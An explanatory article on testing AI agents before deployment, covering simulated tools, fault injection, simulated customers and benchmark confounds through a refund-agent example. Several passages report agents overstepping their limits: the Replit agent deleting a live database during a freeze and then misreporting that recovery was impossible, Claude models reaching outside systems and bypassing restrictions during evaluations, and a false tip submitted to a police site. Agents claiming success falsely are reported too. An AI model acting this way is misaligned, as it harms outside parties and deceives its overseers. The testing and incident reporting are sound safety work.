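# Testing AI agents before deployment with simulation, fault injection and acceptance scenarios

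## What is tested when an agent is tested

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools. A tool is outside software, such as a database, a payment system or a mailbox, that the model can operate through a structured request. A person can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent that makes a mistake may already have moved money or deleted files by the time anyone looks. Developers therefore try to learn how an agent behaves before they connect it to real systems. They can run it against a simulated copy of those systems, break its tools on purpose, or require it to pass written scenarios before release.

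An online shop might want an agent to answer customers who ask for refunds. The agent has three tools, which look up orders, issue refunds and send emails. Even an agent this small can fail in most of the ways that worry people about larger ones.

### The parts of an agent

The model is the part that reads and produces text. It cannot refund anything on its own. The shop's developers give it instructions (perhaps a page on the refund policy) and descriptions of the three tools.

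The runtime is the software around the model that turns its text into action. It sends the model the instructions, the tool descriptions and the conversation so far. If the reply contains a tool call, such as a request to refund 40 dollars on order 4417, the runtime carries it out, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model for the next step. The runtime also determines when the agent stops and what happens if a tool does not respond.

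The last part is the permissions, which limit what the runtime will carry out. For example, the shop might allow refunds up to 100 dollars and require a person's approval above that. The runtime enforces this limit, whereas the model may fail to follow a written instruction not to exceed 100 dollars.

Other writers divide an agent into different parts. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* lists four (model, harness, tools and environment), and much of the literature calls the runtime a harness or a scaffold. There is little dispute about the main point. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, argues that evaluating a model alone is not enough to judge a deployed agent, because what acts is the model together with its tools, memory, permissions, control loop and recovery procedures.

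The same model can score differently in different runtimes. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, in one standardised runtime and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own runtime for programming. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran one model in four runtimes on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and its score varied by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. This test is closer to the refund agent's work but is weaker evidence, because it used only 15 tasks with one run each and chance could account for a difference of about that size.

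Zhang and colleagues got a more telling result on a different benchmark, in which agents collect trade records from a deliberately faulty data service. At first, the runtime retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result by itself. Two leading models scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The researchers then had the model make those decisions and compared the submitted records with the true ones. Eight models that had looked alike now scored anywhere from 0.974 down to zero. If the shop's runtime repeats a refund request whenever the payment system is slow, whether a customer gets paid twice depends on the runtime, and a better model will not help.

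The runtime matters much more for some tasks than for others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely model rankings agree across runtimes, and found agreement as low as 0.151 on one web-browsing benchmark and as high as 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. The low figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.577. Someone comparing models should test each in several runtimes, but a team about to deploy one model in one runtime needs to test only that combination.

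### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived broken and asks for a refund. A run might go like this:

1. The agent looks up order 4417. The tool returns one kettle, price 40 dollars, with a delivery date six days ago.
2. The agent calls the refund tool for 40 dollars. The payment system pays, but its reply gets lost on the way back, and the runtime reports a timeout.
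3. The agent calls the refund tool again, and this time a confirmation arrives.
4. The agent emails the customer a receipt for 40 dollars.
5. The agent ends with a courteous message that the money is on its way.

Engineers call the full record of such a run a trajectory: the messages, the tool calls and their results, and the final state of the shop's systems. In this run, the last message is fine, but the shop has paid 80 dollars for a 40-dollar kettle.

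A programmer can test an ordinary function, such as one that computes sales tax, by giving it a price and comparing the result with the correct figure. Testing the agent's final message the same way would pass this run. Comparing its tool calls with a fixed list (look up, refund, email) would correctly fail this run, but would also fail a good run in which the agent responds to the timeout by looking up the order again, sees that the refund went through, and sends the email. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 business tasks, avoids this problem by not requiring any particular sequence. Its main check compares the database at the end of the run with the state the task should have produced.

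Repeating the test may not reproduce the fault either. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) gave four models 200 questions to answer with search tools, ten times each. The most consistent model averaged 2.3 different sequences of actions per question, and the least consistent averaged 4.2. Some of that variation might come from the tools rather than the model, so *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used simulated tools that always return the same result for the same request. Across 1,140 runs of six models, the agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order (a similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical). The inputs they gave those tools overlapped less, at 0.69, and their final messages matched word for word in under 5% of comparisons.

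Yagubyan concludes that tests should check tool calls, not wording. He also found that variation in the choice and order of tools predicted failure, but variation in the details of the calls did not. This is reassuring for search phrases and date formats, which made up much of the variation in his tasks, but it would be rash to extend the finding to the refund agent, where the details include the amount and the order number.

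These were mostly older models, but *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) included releases up to mid-2026 and still found that agents often solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. This happened even though the researchers had turned off the deliberate randomness in word choice wherever a model allowed it. Small numerical differences in how servers process a request are enough to make two runs differ. A single pass is therefore weak evidence of reliability, and developers who need dependable behaviour look at pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k runs of the same task.

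Courteous messages that hide a wrong result are common. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 9,876 customer-service trajectories for cases where the agent claimed to have finished but the database showed otherwise. In the airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could act on the system, these cases made up 44–52% of all failures. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the current state, the share was 3%.

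An agent can be wrong about having completed a task even when it has some evidence. *OfficePrism* (2026) describes an agent that had to switch off a user's automatic email reply. It picked the right account and tool, but passed the text "False" instead of the logical value false. The software treats any non-empty text as true, so the reply stayed on. The call returned no error, and the agent reported success, quoting the returned value and timestamp as proof.

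### Five ways to get a refund wrong

For the shop's agent, a useful list of failures would include at least these:

- It refunds the same order twice, as in the run above.
- It refunds on the basis of a wrong order record. The lookup tool returns another customer's order, or an old price, in perfect format, and 400 dollars go out instead of 40.
- It refunds an order that the policy excludes, perhaps because the customer keeps insisting.
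- It tells the customer that the refund has gone through after the refund tool has returned an error.
- It pays the right amount for the right order but skips a required step, such as confirming that the person writing is the buyer.

A check of the final database would miss the last of these. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls it corrupt success, an outcome that counts as correct although the agent broke the procedure. Catching it requires examining the trajectory as well as the end state. Errors over money deserve particular attention, because incorrect charges and refunds were the most frequent rule violations in Rabanser and colleagues' analysis of 15 models on τ-bench, although the newest models committed far fewer violations overall. A language model classified the violations, so the exact counts may be somewhat off.

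In the best-known failure outside a test, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database in July 2025. Replit lets people create software by describing it, and Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was using the agent to build an app. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that the agent deleted it during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he restored it himself.

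SaaStr's own account shows that the model was only part of the problem. Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing, eleven times in capital letters, but Replit's system had no way to enforce a freeze. Development work and the live app also shared one database, which the users had not realised. It is less clear why the agent ran the command. The agent said it had panicked at empty query results, but it had also made the false claim about recovery, so its explanation is weak evidence.

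Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced a separation of development and live databases. According to Replit's current documentation, agent sessions connect to the development database, where a mistaken deletion does not directly affect live data.

### Where the three methods come from

Safety engineers have long given people and software a place to make harmless mistakes. By the 1930s, pilots were practising in Edwin Link's mechanical flight trainer. Makers of aircraft and cars later began connecting real control computers to a simulated machine, feeding them sensor readings and checking their commands. This lets them test failed sensors and violent weather without risking a real vehicle. In a simulated test of the refund agent, the agent is real, but the orders, payment system and customer are stand-ins. The shop can see how the agent handles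 a particular request about a particular order without paying out any money. How well the results predict the agent's behaviour with real customers depends on how closely the stand-ins resemble the originals.

The modern practice of breaking systems on purpose to test them comes from Netflix. When the company moved its video service onto rented cloud servers around 2010, its engineers assumed that individual servers would fail. They wrote Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down servers at random in the live service during working hours, when staff could repair whatever broke. Netflix added other programs, including one that delayed replies between parts of the system, and the wider practice became known as chaos engineering. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) applied it to agents by making tool calls time out, hit usage limits or return incomplete data. The shop would use it on the refund agent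 to find out what happens to the money when the payment system pays and then fails to reply, or when the lookup tool returns a plausible but wrong record. A developer would normally run these tests in a simulation first, rather than in the live service as Netflix did, because refunding a customer twice does more harm than having to restart a server.

Acceptance testing began in contracts for custom software. The customer and supplier agree in advance on the tests the finished system must pass. Once it passes, the customer signs for it, and a payment is usually due. In the late 1990s, agile programmers adopted the practice for smaller pieces of work, with customers supplying examples of what each feature had to do. For an agent, the practice is probably valuable mainly because the shop sets the standard before it sees any results. It might require that no run of any scenario end in a double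 payment, then use that rule to decide whether this version of the agent may handle real refunds.

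## Synthetic environments: tools, state and isolation

To test the refund agent without paying anyone, the shop has to connect the agent's three tools to a synthetic environment. This is a stand-in for the order database, the payment system and the mailbox, where the agent's actions have no real effect. The model, its instructions and the runtime should be the same as in live use.

### From setup to reset

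The state of the environment is everything that is true of the shop's systems at a given moment. The agent can't access it directly and, as Qi, Li and colleagues explain in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), has to infer it from observations such as the replies to its tool calls. In the run where the agent refunded one kettle twice, the state after the first refund request included a payment of 40 dollars, but the agent observed only a timeout.

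In symbols, if the state is $s_t$ and the agent makes the tool call $a_t$, the environment works out a new state $s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$ and sends back an observation $o_{t+1} = O(s_{t+1}, a_t)$. $T$ is the rule for how the shop's systems change, and $O$ is the rule for what the agent gets to see. A complete test run has six steps:

1. Set the initial state. The developer writes the records that exist when the customer's message arrives: order 4417 with one kettle at 40 dollars, one payment, no refunds and an empty outbox. A few similar orders belong there too, because an agent cannot pick the wrong order if there is only one. The environment also needs its own fixed date. Otherwise a kettle that arrived six days ago in June will have arrived six months ago in December, and a correct agent will refuse the refund.
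2. Expose the tools. The agent gets the same tool names, descriptions and input formats as in live use, since the model chooses its calls by reading them. The runtime sends the calls to the stand-ins.
3. Apply the agent's actions. When the agent requests a refund, the environment checks the request against the order, adds a payment to the ledger and returns a reply. This repeats for every call until the agent finishes or reaches a limit on steps.
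4. Record the trajectory. The messages and tool calls alone are too little, because a timeout followed by a confirmation looks the same whether the shop paid once or twice. The environment should save its own state as well, preferably after every call.
5. Check the final state. The ledger should show one refund of 40 dollars on order 4417. The check should also cover the rest of the records, or an agent that refunds the right order and cancels the one next to it will pass.
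6. Reset. The environment restores the initial state. Without this step, the next run begins with an order that already has a refund, and an agent that rightly declines to refund it again fails the test. Leftovers can also survive outside the database, for example in notes that the agent keeps between conversations. Teams that run many tests at once usually give each run its own copy of everything.

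### An order must not change by itself

Suppose the agent looks up order 4417 and gets a price of 40 dollars. It reads the refund policy, looks up the order again to be sure, and gets 45 dollars, although nobody has changed the order in between. If the agent then refunds 45 dollars, the run counts as a failure, but the environment caused the error.

A lookup should leave the state unchanged, so $T(s, \text{lookup}) = s$, and two lookups in a row must return the same order unless something acted on it in between. Once a refund goes through, the next lookup must show it. Yagubyan's simulated tools would break this rule because their replies never changed, so an agent checking whether its refund went through would keep getting the old answer.

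People and programs other than the agent can also change the order. A customer might cancel it halfway through the conversation, or a warehouse program might mark it as returned. These events make good tests if the developer adds them on purpose and the trajectory includes them.

Real systems are sometimes slightly inconsistent, too. Large databases often keep several copies of each record, and a lookup just after a change may reach a copy that has not been updated yet. An agent that issues a second refund because it cannot yet see the first would show no fault in a perfectly consistent environment. It is probably best to build a consistent environment first and then add this delay deliberately, so that testers know whether an odd reply was part of the test.

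How well an environment keeps its state depends mostly on what handles the tool calls, which is commonly a copy of the real software, a hand-written imitation, a language model, or a recording.

### A copy of the real software

The most faithful stand-in for the shop's order system is a second copy of it. Developers install the copy on a machine that can't connect to the live system and fill it with invented orders. When the agent looks up order 4417 or requests a refund, the same code runs as in live use, with the same rules, error messages and quirks. Those quirks can determine the test result. For instance, the email software in OfficePrism treats the text "False" as true, which a developer imitating it from its documentation could easily have missed.

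Installing a whole system, filling it with data and resetting it for every run takes time and computing power, and the shop can't copy some of the software. A payment company, for example, will not share its code. It will usually offer a test mode with fake cards and money, but that is also a stand-in, and the shop has to trust that it behaves like the live service.

A copy also lacks conditions that come from use rather than code, such as years of messy records, heavy traffic or a bank that takes three days to respond. The reply to a refund request rarely gets lost on a quiet test machine, so the agent could pass a thousand runs without meeting the timeout that led it to pay twice. But if someone causes the timeout on purpose, a copy is the most reliable way to find out whether the system accepts a second refund.

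### A mock that keeps state

A mock is a small program that imitates a tool. The refund mock needs a table of orders and perhaps a few dozen lines of code to find the order, reject any amount above its price, add the payment to a ledger and return a confirmation. The lookup mock reads the same ledger, so it shows the refund afterwards. A mock like this responds almost instantly, costs next to nothing to run and behaves the same way every time.

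*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) surveys simulated environments made of text, such as web pages, terminal output and tool replies. Some represent their state in prose, some in structured records and some in executable code. Prose is the easiest for a language model to produce, but does little to keep the state consistent. Code is more reproducible and better at enforcing constraints, provided the domain has precise rules, as refunds mostly do.

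A mock contains only the behaviour its author thought of. Suppose the author of a mock payment system compares each refund with the price of the order but forgets to subtract earlier refunds. The mock will then refund the same order twice. If the real payment system would have refused the second refund, the agent fails the test for a loss that could not have happened. The opposite mistake is worse. If the mock refuses a second refund that the real system would accept, the shop deploys an agent that loses money. Developers can catch some of these errors by sending the same requests to the mock and to the payment company's test mode and comparing the replies. They have to repeat this whenever the real service changes.

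Language models can now write much of the code for mock environments. Li and colleagues describe systems in which a model writes an environment's code, a computer runs it, and any errors go back to the model for correction. This makes it practical to build many mocks. But a program with the wrong refund limit runs without an error, so a person who knows the shop's rules still has to read the code.

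### A language model that invents the response

A second language model can also simulate the tools. Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced this method for testing agent safety with their system ToolEmu, in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2023). They gave GPT-4 the description of a tool, the history of the run and the agent's latest call, and had it write what the tool would return, so nobody had to build the tool. In one version, the simulating model also steered events towards situations where the agent was likely to do harm, and another model then judged the agent's safety.

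The researchers tried this with 144 test cases and 36 sets of tools, including banking and email. Even the safest of the 2023 agents they tested failed in 23.9% of cases. To check the method itself, people reviewed the failures and judged that 68.8% would be genuine failures in real use. The rest came from an unrealistic simulation or a mistaken judgement that the agent had failed. The researchers also took seven severe failures from a simulated computer terminal and reproduced six on a real one. Preparing the real terminal took eight hours, compared with under fifteen minutes for the simulation.

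In the shop example, the simulating model would read the refund tool's description and the request for 40 dollars, then write a confirmation with a made-up reference number. If the agent sent the request again, the model might confirm a second payment or reply that the order already has a refund. Both replies are plausible, but neither is evidence of what the shop's payment system would do. There is also no ledger to inspect afterwards unless the developers add one.

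Consistency is the other weakness. Without a ledger, the simulating model can keep track of the state only by rereading the conversation, and each new reply may contradict an earlier one. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained to predict the next state were right about 99% of the time for a single step, in well-structured settings such as text games about household chores. If errors were independent, the chance of completing 30 steps without one would be $0.99^{30}$, or about 74%. Real errors probably cluster, so this is a rough estimate, and a model without that training could do much worse when simulating a messier system.

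A model can instead predict only what each action changes, so it doesn't have to rewrite a long web page after every click. Li and colleagues report that in one comparison this worked about as well over short sequences of actions, but deteriorated fastest as sequences grew longer. For refunds, it is simpler for the shop to keep orders and payments in an ordinary database and have the model write only text with no single correct version, such as the note a customer attached to an order.

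A simulating model takes little work to set up but is relatively expensive to run, since every tool call becomes a call to a language model. It is most useful early on, when the shop is still deciding whether to build a new tool for the agent.

### A recorded response

The last option is to save the real tools' responses and play them back when the agent makes the same requests. A recording reproduces the real format and values, including undocumented fields. It requires little beyond storage and removing customers' personal details. However, when replaying recorded use with a new version of an agent, OpenAI uses a tool simulator and the bank Nubank uses mock tools.

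A recording is limited as a test environment partly because a new run seldom follows the old one exactly. If the recorded agent refunded 40 dollars and the new one tries to refund 35, the recording has no reply to play back.

A recording can even penalise the better agent. Suppose the earlier run contains one lookup of order 4417, from before the refund. In the new run the refund request times out, and the agent looks up the order again to check whether the refund went through. The recording returns the pre-refund record, so the agent concludes that the refund failed and sends it again. A careless agent that told the customer everything was fine without checking might pass.

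Recordings are therefore safest for information the agent cannot change, such as the shop's product catalogue. For the refund agent, I expect a copy of the order system combined with a mock or test-mode payment service to provide most of the value, because those keep a ledger.

### When isolation fails

These tests are safe only if their actions stay inside the environment. The refund agent could be isolated by using a network with no route to the live payment system, passwords that work only on the stand-ins, and an email tool that files messages without sending them. Someone has to configure each of these and can get it wrong. Some Replit users, for example, did not realise that their development work and live apps shared a database.

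Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, all built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Telling a model that it is in a simulation does not contain it, and may increase the risk by giving it less reason to treat the systems it finds as real.

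Anthropic identified three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of runs that had also had internet access. The company discovered those runs in August, while preparing transcripts for the evaluation group METR, and found a fourth case among them, dating from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found no further cases as serious. Complete recordings made these searches possible, but the searches came months too late to protect the people whose systems the model had entered.

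Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a faster safeguard, a program that watches for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly obtaining internet access. The program blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also reports that a review of recent internal tests found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own isolation software to reach forbidden outside systems. The review also found several misconfigurations that models had used, none of which compromised any outside system.

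Further cases became public on October 9. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers four kinds of behaviour: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and evading the limits of a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier ones.

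In one test, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), a model was told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a police site about unsolved murders, and on July 18 the model submitted a false tip there. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it in October, when Anthropic told them. The model didn't have to get past any barrier, because the test included real websites.

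Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. This is awkward for testers because an agent needs some persistence to be useful when a tool fails. The company said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) adds that the cut applies to all evaluations until the company can guarantee control of its agents.

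Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and was deliberately given access to the live internet. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. This was a hacking exercise with the model's usual cyber safeguards turned off, so the rate is a poor guide to how a refund agent would behave. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

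### Reading from live services

Connecting a shop's agent to live systems can be risky even if the agent only needs to look things up. Live product pages and delivery records are always current, but two of the four kinds of behaviour in Anthropic's October account began with reading, when the model was seeking information and got around the limits on obtaining it. A connection that can load a web page can usually submit a form as well. Even loading an address can have an effect, such as cancelling a subscription when someone clicks a link in an email.

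The shop therefore has to enforce read-only access at the connection, outside the model. For its own order records, it can give the test a database account that has no right to change anything, or better, a separate copy with the customers' details removed. For websites, it can route every request through a program that allows only listed addresses and blocks form submissions. A search query can still carry a customer's name to an outside company, and a listed site may have an address that triggers an action when opened.

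Saving the pages beforehand and serving them inside the environment avoids these problems. It also keeps the state consistent, since a live price that changes between two runs makes it hard to know why the agent behaved differently. The saved pages will go out of date, and an agent that follows a link beyond them will find nothing, but these limitations seem minor for most tests of a refund agent. If the shop needs to check the connection to a live service, an ordinary script can do most of the checking without an agent.

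The shop can test the isolation in the same way. Before each batch of runs, a script inside the environment tries to reach an outside address, send an email and make a refund through the live payment system using the test password. If any attempt succeeds, the batch should not start. The refund should be for one cent, on an order the shop placed itself, in case it goes through.

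## Simulated users and how far they differ from people

Besides an isolated order system and a payment service that moves no money, a test of the refund agent needs a customer. The shop could write the customer's messages in advance, but a fixed script fails as soon as the agent asks a question the scriptwriter did not expect. Hiring people to play the customer is slow, and every run costs money. Most benchmarks of such agents therefore use a simulated user, a second language model that plays the customer and replies to whatever the agent writes.

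### How a simulated user works

The simulating model gets a private brief that the agent never sees. For the broken kettle, the brief might contain:

- a goal: get the 40 dollars back on the original card, not as store credit
- facts: the customer is Maria Lopez, postcode 60614, the kettle arrived six days ago with a cracked base, and she does not remember the order number
- a manner of speaking: short messages, slightly impatient, no greeting
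- a stopping rule: end the conversation once the agent has confirmed the refund or finally refused it

The facts in the brief need the most care. The brief has to include what the customer does not know, or the model may invent details such as an order number. It should also tell the model to hold facts back until the agent asks for them, because the agent's job includes finding them out.

After each message from the agent, the test program sends the simulating model the brief and the conversation so far, and the model writes the customer's reply without seeing the agent's tool calls. When the stopping rule applies, the model writes an agreed marker and the program ends the run. A turn limit ends conversations that keep repeating without progress.

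A run might open with the customer writing "kettle came broken, want my money back". The agent asks for her name and postcode, and she sends "Maria Lopez 60614". The agent then asks for the order number, and she answers "no idea", so it looks up her orders, finds two kettles and asks which one she means. She replies "the 40 dollar one". The agent issues the refund and confirms it, and the simulating model writes the marker.

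A less carefully designed simulated user would give the name, postcode, price and delivery date in one polite opening message. The agent would issue the same refund without asking anything, and the shop would not learn whether the agent checks a customer's identity.

### τ-bench and τ²-bench

Most studies of simulated users build on τ-bench, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2024. It has 115 retail tasks, such as returning a delivered order, and 50 airline tasks, such as changing a booking. The agent has a database, tools and a company policy, and the simulated customer has a written instruction. According to *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), the agent passes a task if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent's messages contain all the information the task requires.

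The simulating model's instructions tell it to reveal information gradually, invent nothing and stop once it has achieved its goal. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, points out that a customer simulated this way cannot decide against its assigned goal and pursues it for as long as the conversation lasts.

τ²-bench, from 2025, lets the user act too. In its telecom tasks the agent can change things in the phone company's systems, but the customer holds the phone. If the phone is in airplane mode, the agent has to explain how to turn that off, and the simulated user has to do it with a tool call of its own. This tests whether an agent can guide someone and check the result. It also allows a new kind of error. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, describe a run in which the simulated customer announced that it was turning airplane mode off but never made the call.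 The phone stayed in airplane mode, and the agent passed the task anyway.

### The same tasks with people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, hired 451 people in the United States to play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 models in the same role. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of runs with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding in up to 77.8% of runs. Some errors in τ-bench's answer key make the exact rates less reliable, but the tasks were the same for people and models.

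Differences in how people and GPT-4o wrote may explain why the agent had an easier time with GPT-4o. In the transcripts, 29.0% of people's messages were three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. People included a polite word in 15.3% of their messages, and GPT-4o did in 49.0%. In a task about returning an air purifier, one participant answered a request for identification with "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o gave the same facts in full sentences, thanked the agent and finished in three turns.

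The researchers combined six measures of similarity into an index from 0 to 100. People compared with other people scored 92.7, and the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Stronger models were not reliably better at playing customers. Four models trained specially to imitate users or sound human did no better. Agents succeeded less often with them than with people, probably because those four models had trouble following the task instructions.

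Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to behave more like a person on 50 tasks by revealing information gradually, expressing uncertainty and showing frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the overall index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. A better prompt may exist, but finding it would require human conversations for comparison.

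Simulated users also tend to ask for everything at once outside customer service. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares 2,124 human and 1,856 simulated conversations about planning trips, meals, gifts and study. Simulated users were more likely to request a complete plan at the start, except for gifts, while people more often worked step by step.

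### The choice of simulating model and the choice of people

Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on the 115 retail tasks and changed only the model simulating the user. Success ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each simulating model had only three runs, so chance could explain part of the nine-point difference. Jain and Sandhu found a wider range with a newer agent, GPT-5.5, whose average success across 375 tasks ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on which of seven models simulated the user. If the shop changes its simulating model between two versions of the refund agent, it can easily mistake the resulting change in success rate for an improvement in the agent.

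People differ as well. Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the retail tasks, chosen to cover six levels of difficulty. They measured how badly the simulation predicted each group's results with

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i w_i \,\bigl| s_i^{\text{people}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}} \bigr|$$

where $s_i$ is the agent's success rate at difficulty level $i$ and $w_i$ is the share of the group's runs at that level. The error was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group, at 39.4% against 50.6%. Among people over 55 the rates were 33.4% and 52.1%, although the lower figure comes from only 22 participants. Among those aged 18 to 34, the simulation predicted results for Indian participants as poorly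 as for African American Vernacular speakers, with an error of 18.9 points for both.

A shop that tests with one simulated customer gets one success rate, which doesn't measure such differences. If the shop's customers speak several dialects, it needs some test conversations with people who speak them.

These human results also have a weakness, because the participants were playing a role. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed runs with people and 45 with simulated users. They attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the user, compared with 40.0% of those with simulated users. Some participants presumably misread or forgot part of their assignment. A real customer might give a wrong order number or change her mind, but she is unlikely to forget that she wants a refund. Role-playing may therefore explain part of the gap between simulated and human success. Zhou and colleagues reduced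 this problem by using a language model to screen out conversations in which the participant had played the part badly.

### Wording, decisions and obedience

A simulated user can resemble a real customer in its wording (the length, tone and order of what it writes) and in its decisions, such as whether to accept store credit, keep arguing or give up. It can also follow its assigned role, revealing only what the brief allows and pursuing the goal it was given. The comparisons with role-players are most informative about wording, because the researchers had already decided what the participants wanted.

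Chen studied customers who were deciding whether to spend their own money. A Chinese matchmaking service had used an AI sales agent in 2,790 conversations with parents seeking partners for their adult children, and 793 ended in payment. Chen took 374 of these conversations, stopped each at up to three points, and had a model simulate the parent's next message. A language model then rated the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale from resisting to deciding to buy.

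The simulated parents showed more interest than the real ones, by an average of 0.40 steps when the real parent never paid and 0.09 steps when the parent did. Among the non-buyers, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. For example, a simulated parent asked "How much?" where the real one wrote "Busy".

The contrast between buyers and non-buyers is weaker evidence than it seems for Chen's conclusion that simulators fail specifically on people who walk away. A parent's loss of interest may first show in the very message the simulator has to predict. Even a perfect simulator, knowing only the conversation so far, would then overestimate the interest of parents who later left and underestimate that of parents who later paid. After Chen told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient, the results roughly fit this pattern, at 0.10 steps too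 high for non-buyers and 0.19 too low for buyers.

The ordinary simulator's tendency to overstate interest is harder to explain away, because it remains when buyers and non-buyers are combined. After a sales pitch, 45.3% of real parents were considering the purchase, compared with 75.2% of simulated ones. All these results come from one service and cover only the next message, so the size of the effect on refunds is unknown. The direction seems likely to hold, since language models learn to be helpful and rarely see examples of people losing interest and going quiet.

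Whether a simulated user follows its brief is easier to check, because the brief is the standard. Jain and Sandhu had Claude Opus 4.8 turn each task's brief into about six yes-or-no criteria and apply them to 2,618 runs. In 24.4% of the runs where the agent succeeded, the simulated user had broken at least one criterion. The most common breach, in 480 runs, was giving information before the agent asked. This changed the agent's success rate by only about 4 percentage points, but in successful runs with this breach the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls, so it got the same score for less work. Abandoning or changing the goal was rarer, with 134 cases, and cut the success rate by about 51 points.

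A mechanical check of the telecom runs found 54 in which the user had skipped a required action, but the grading model had passed 23 of those on every criterion.

Doing well on one kind of fidelity does not guarantee the others, because each depends on something different. A model can learn to write "maria lopez 60614" in lower case and still reveal the order number too early. It can follow its brief exactly and therefore never give up on a refund that a real customer would have abandoned after the second question. A model's performance can differ even between closely related behaviours. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, Qwen3-235B scored higher than GPT-5.1 for communication style (60.8 against 47.3 out of 100) but lower for reactions to things going wrong (56.3 against 88.1).

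The refund agent's success rate does not reveal these problems either. In Jain and Sandhu's telecom tasks, the agent scored 94.7% whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini played the customer. But Sonnet kept to its brief in only 47.4% of runs, compared with 73.7% for the older, cheaper GPT-4.1-mini.

### Can a biased simulator still rank two versions?

People who defend simulated users can accept most of this. A shop choosing between two versions of its agent needs to know which is better, not the exact success rate with real customers. A simulator that overstates both success rates equally will still rank the versions correctly. Zhou and colleagues themselves recommend simulators for fast, broad comparisons.

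The argument depends on the word "equally". Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the two versions' success rates with real customers, and $b_A$ and $b_B$ the amounts the simulator adds to each. The measured difference is

$$m_B - m_A = (s_B - s_A) + (b_B - b_A).$$

If the bias is the same for both versions, the last bracket is zero. Suppose version A really succeeds 60% of the time and version B 65%. If the simulator adds 14 points to both, it reports 74% and 79%, which keeps them in the right order. If it adds 14 points to A but 6 to B, it reports 74% and 71%, and the shop releases A, the worse agent.

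A simulator's errors depend on what the agent does, so they probably bias the results for some agents more than others. Suppose version A asks customers to identify themselves and version B tends to guess. If the simulated customer volunteers everything, B has no need to guess, and the test misses A's advantage. Similarly, a pushy sales agent would gain more from Chen's simulated parents than a restrained one.

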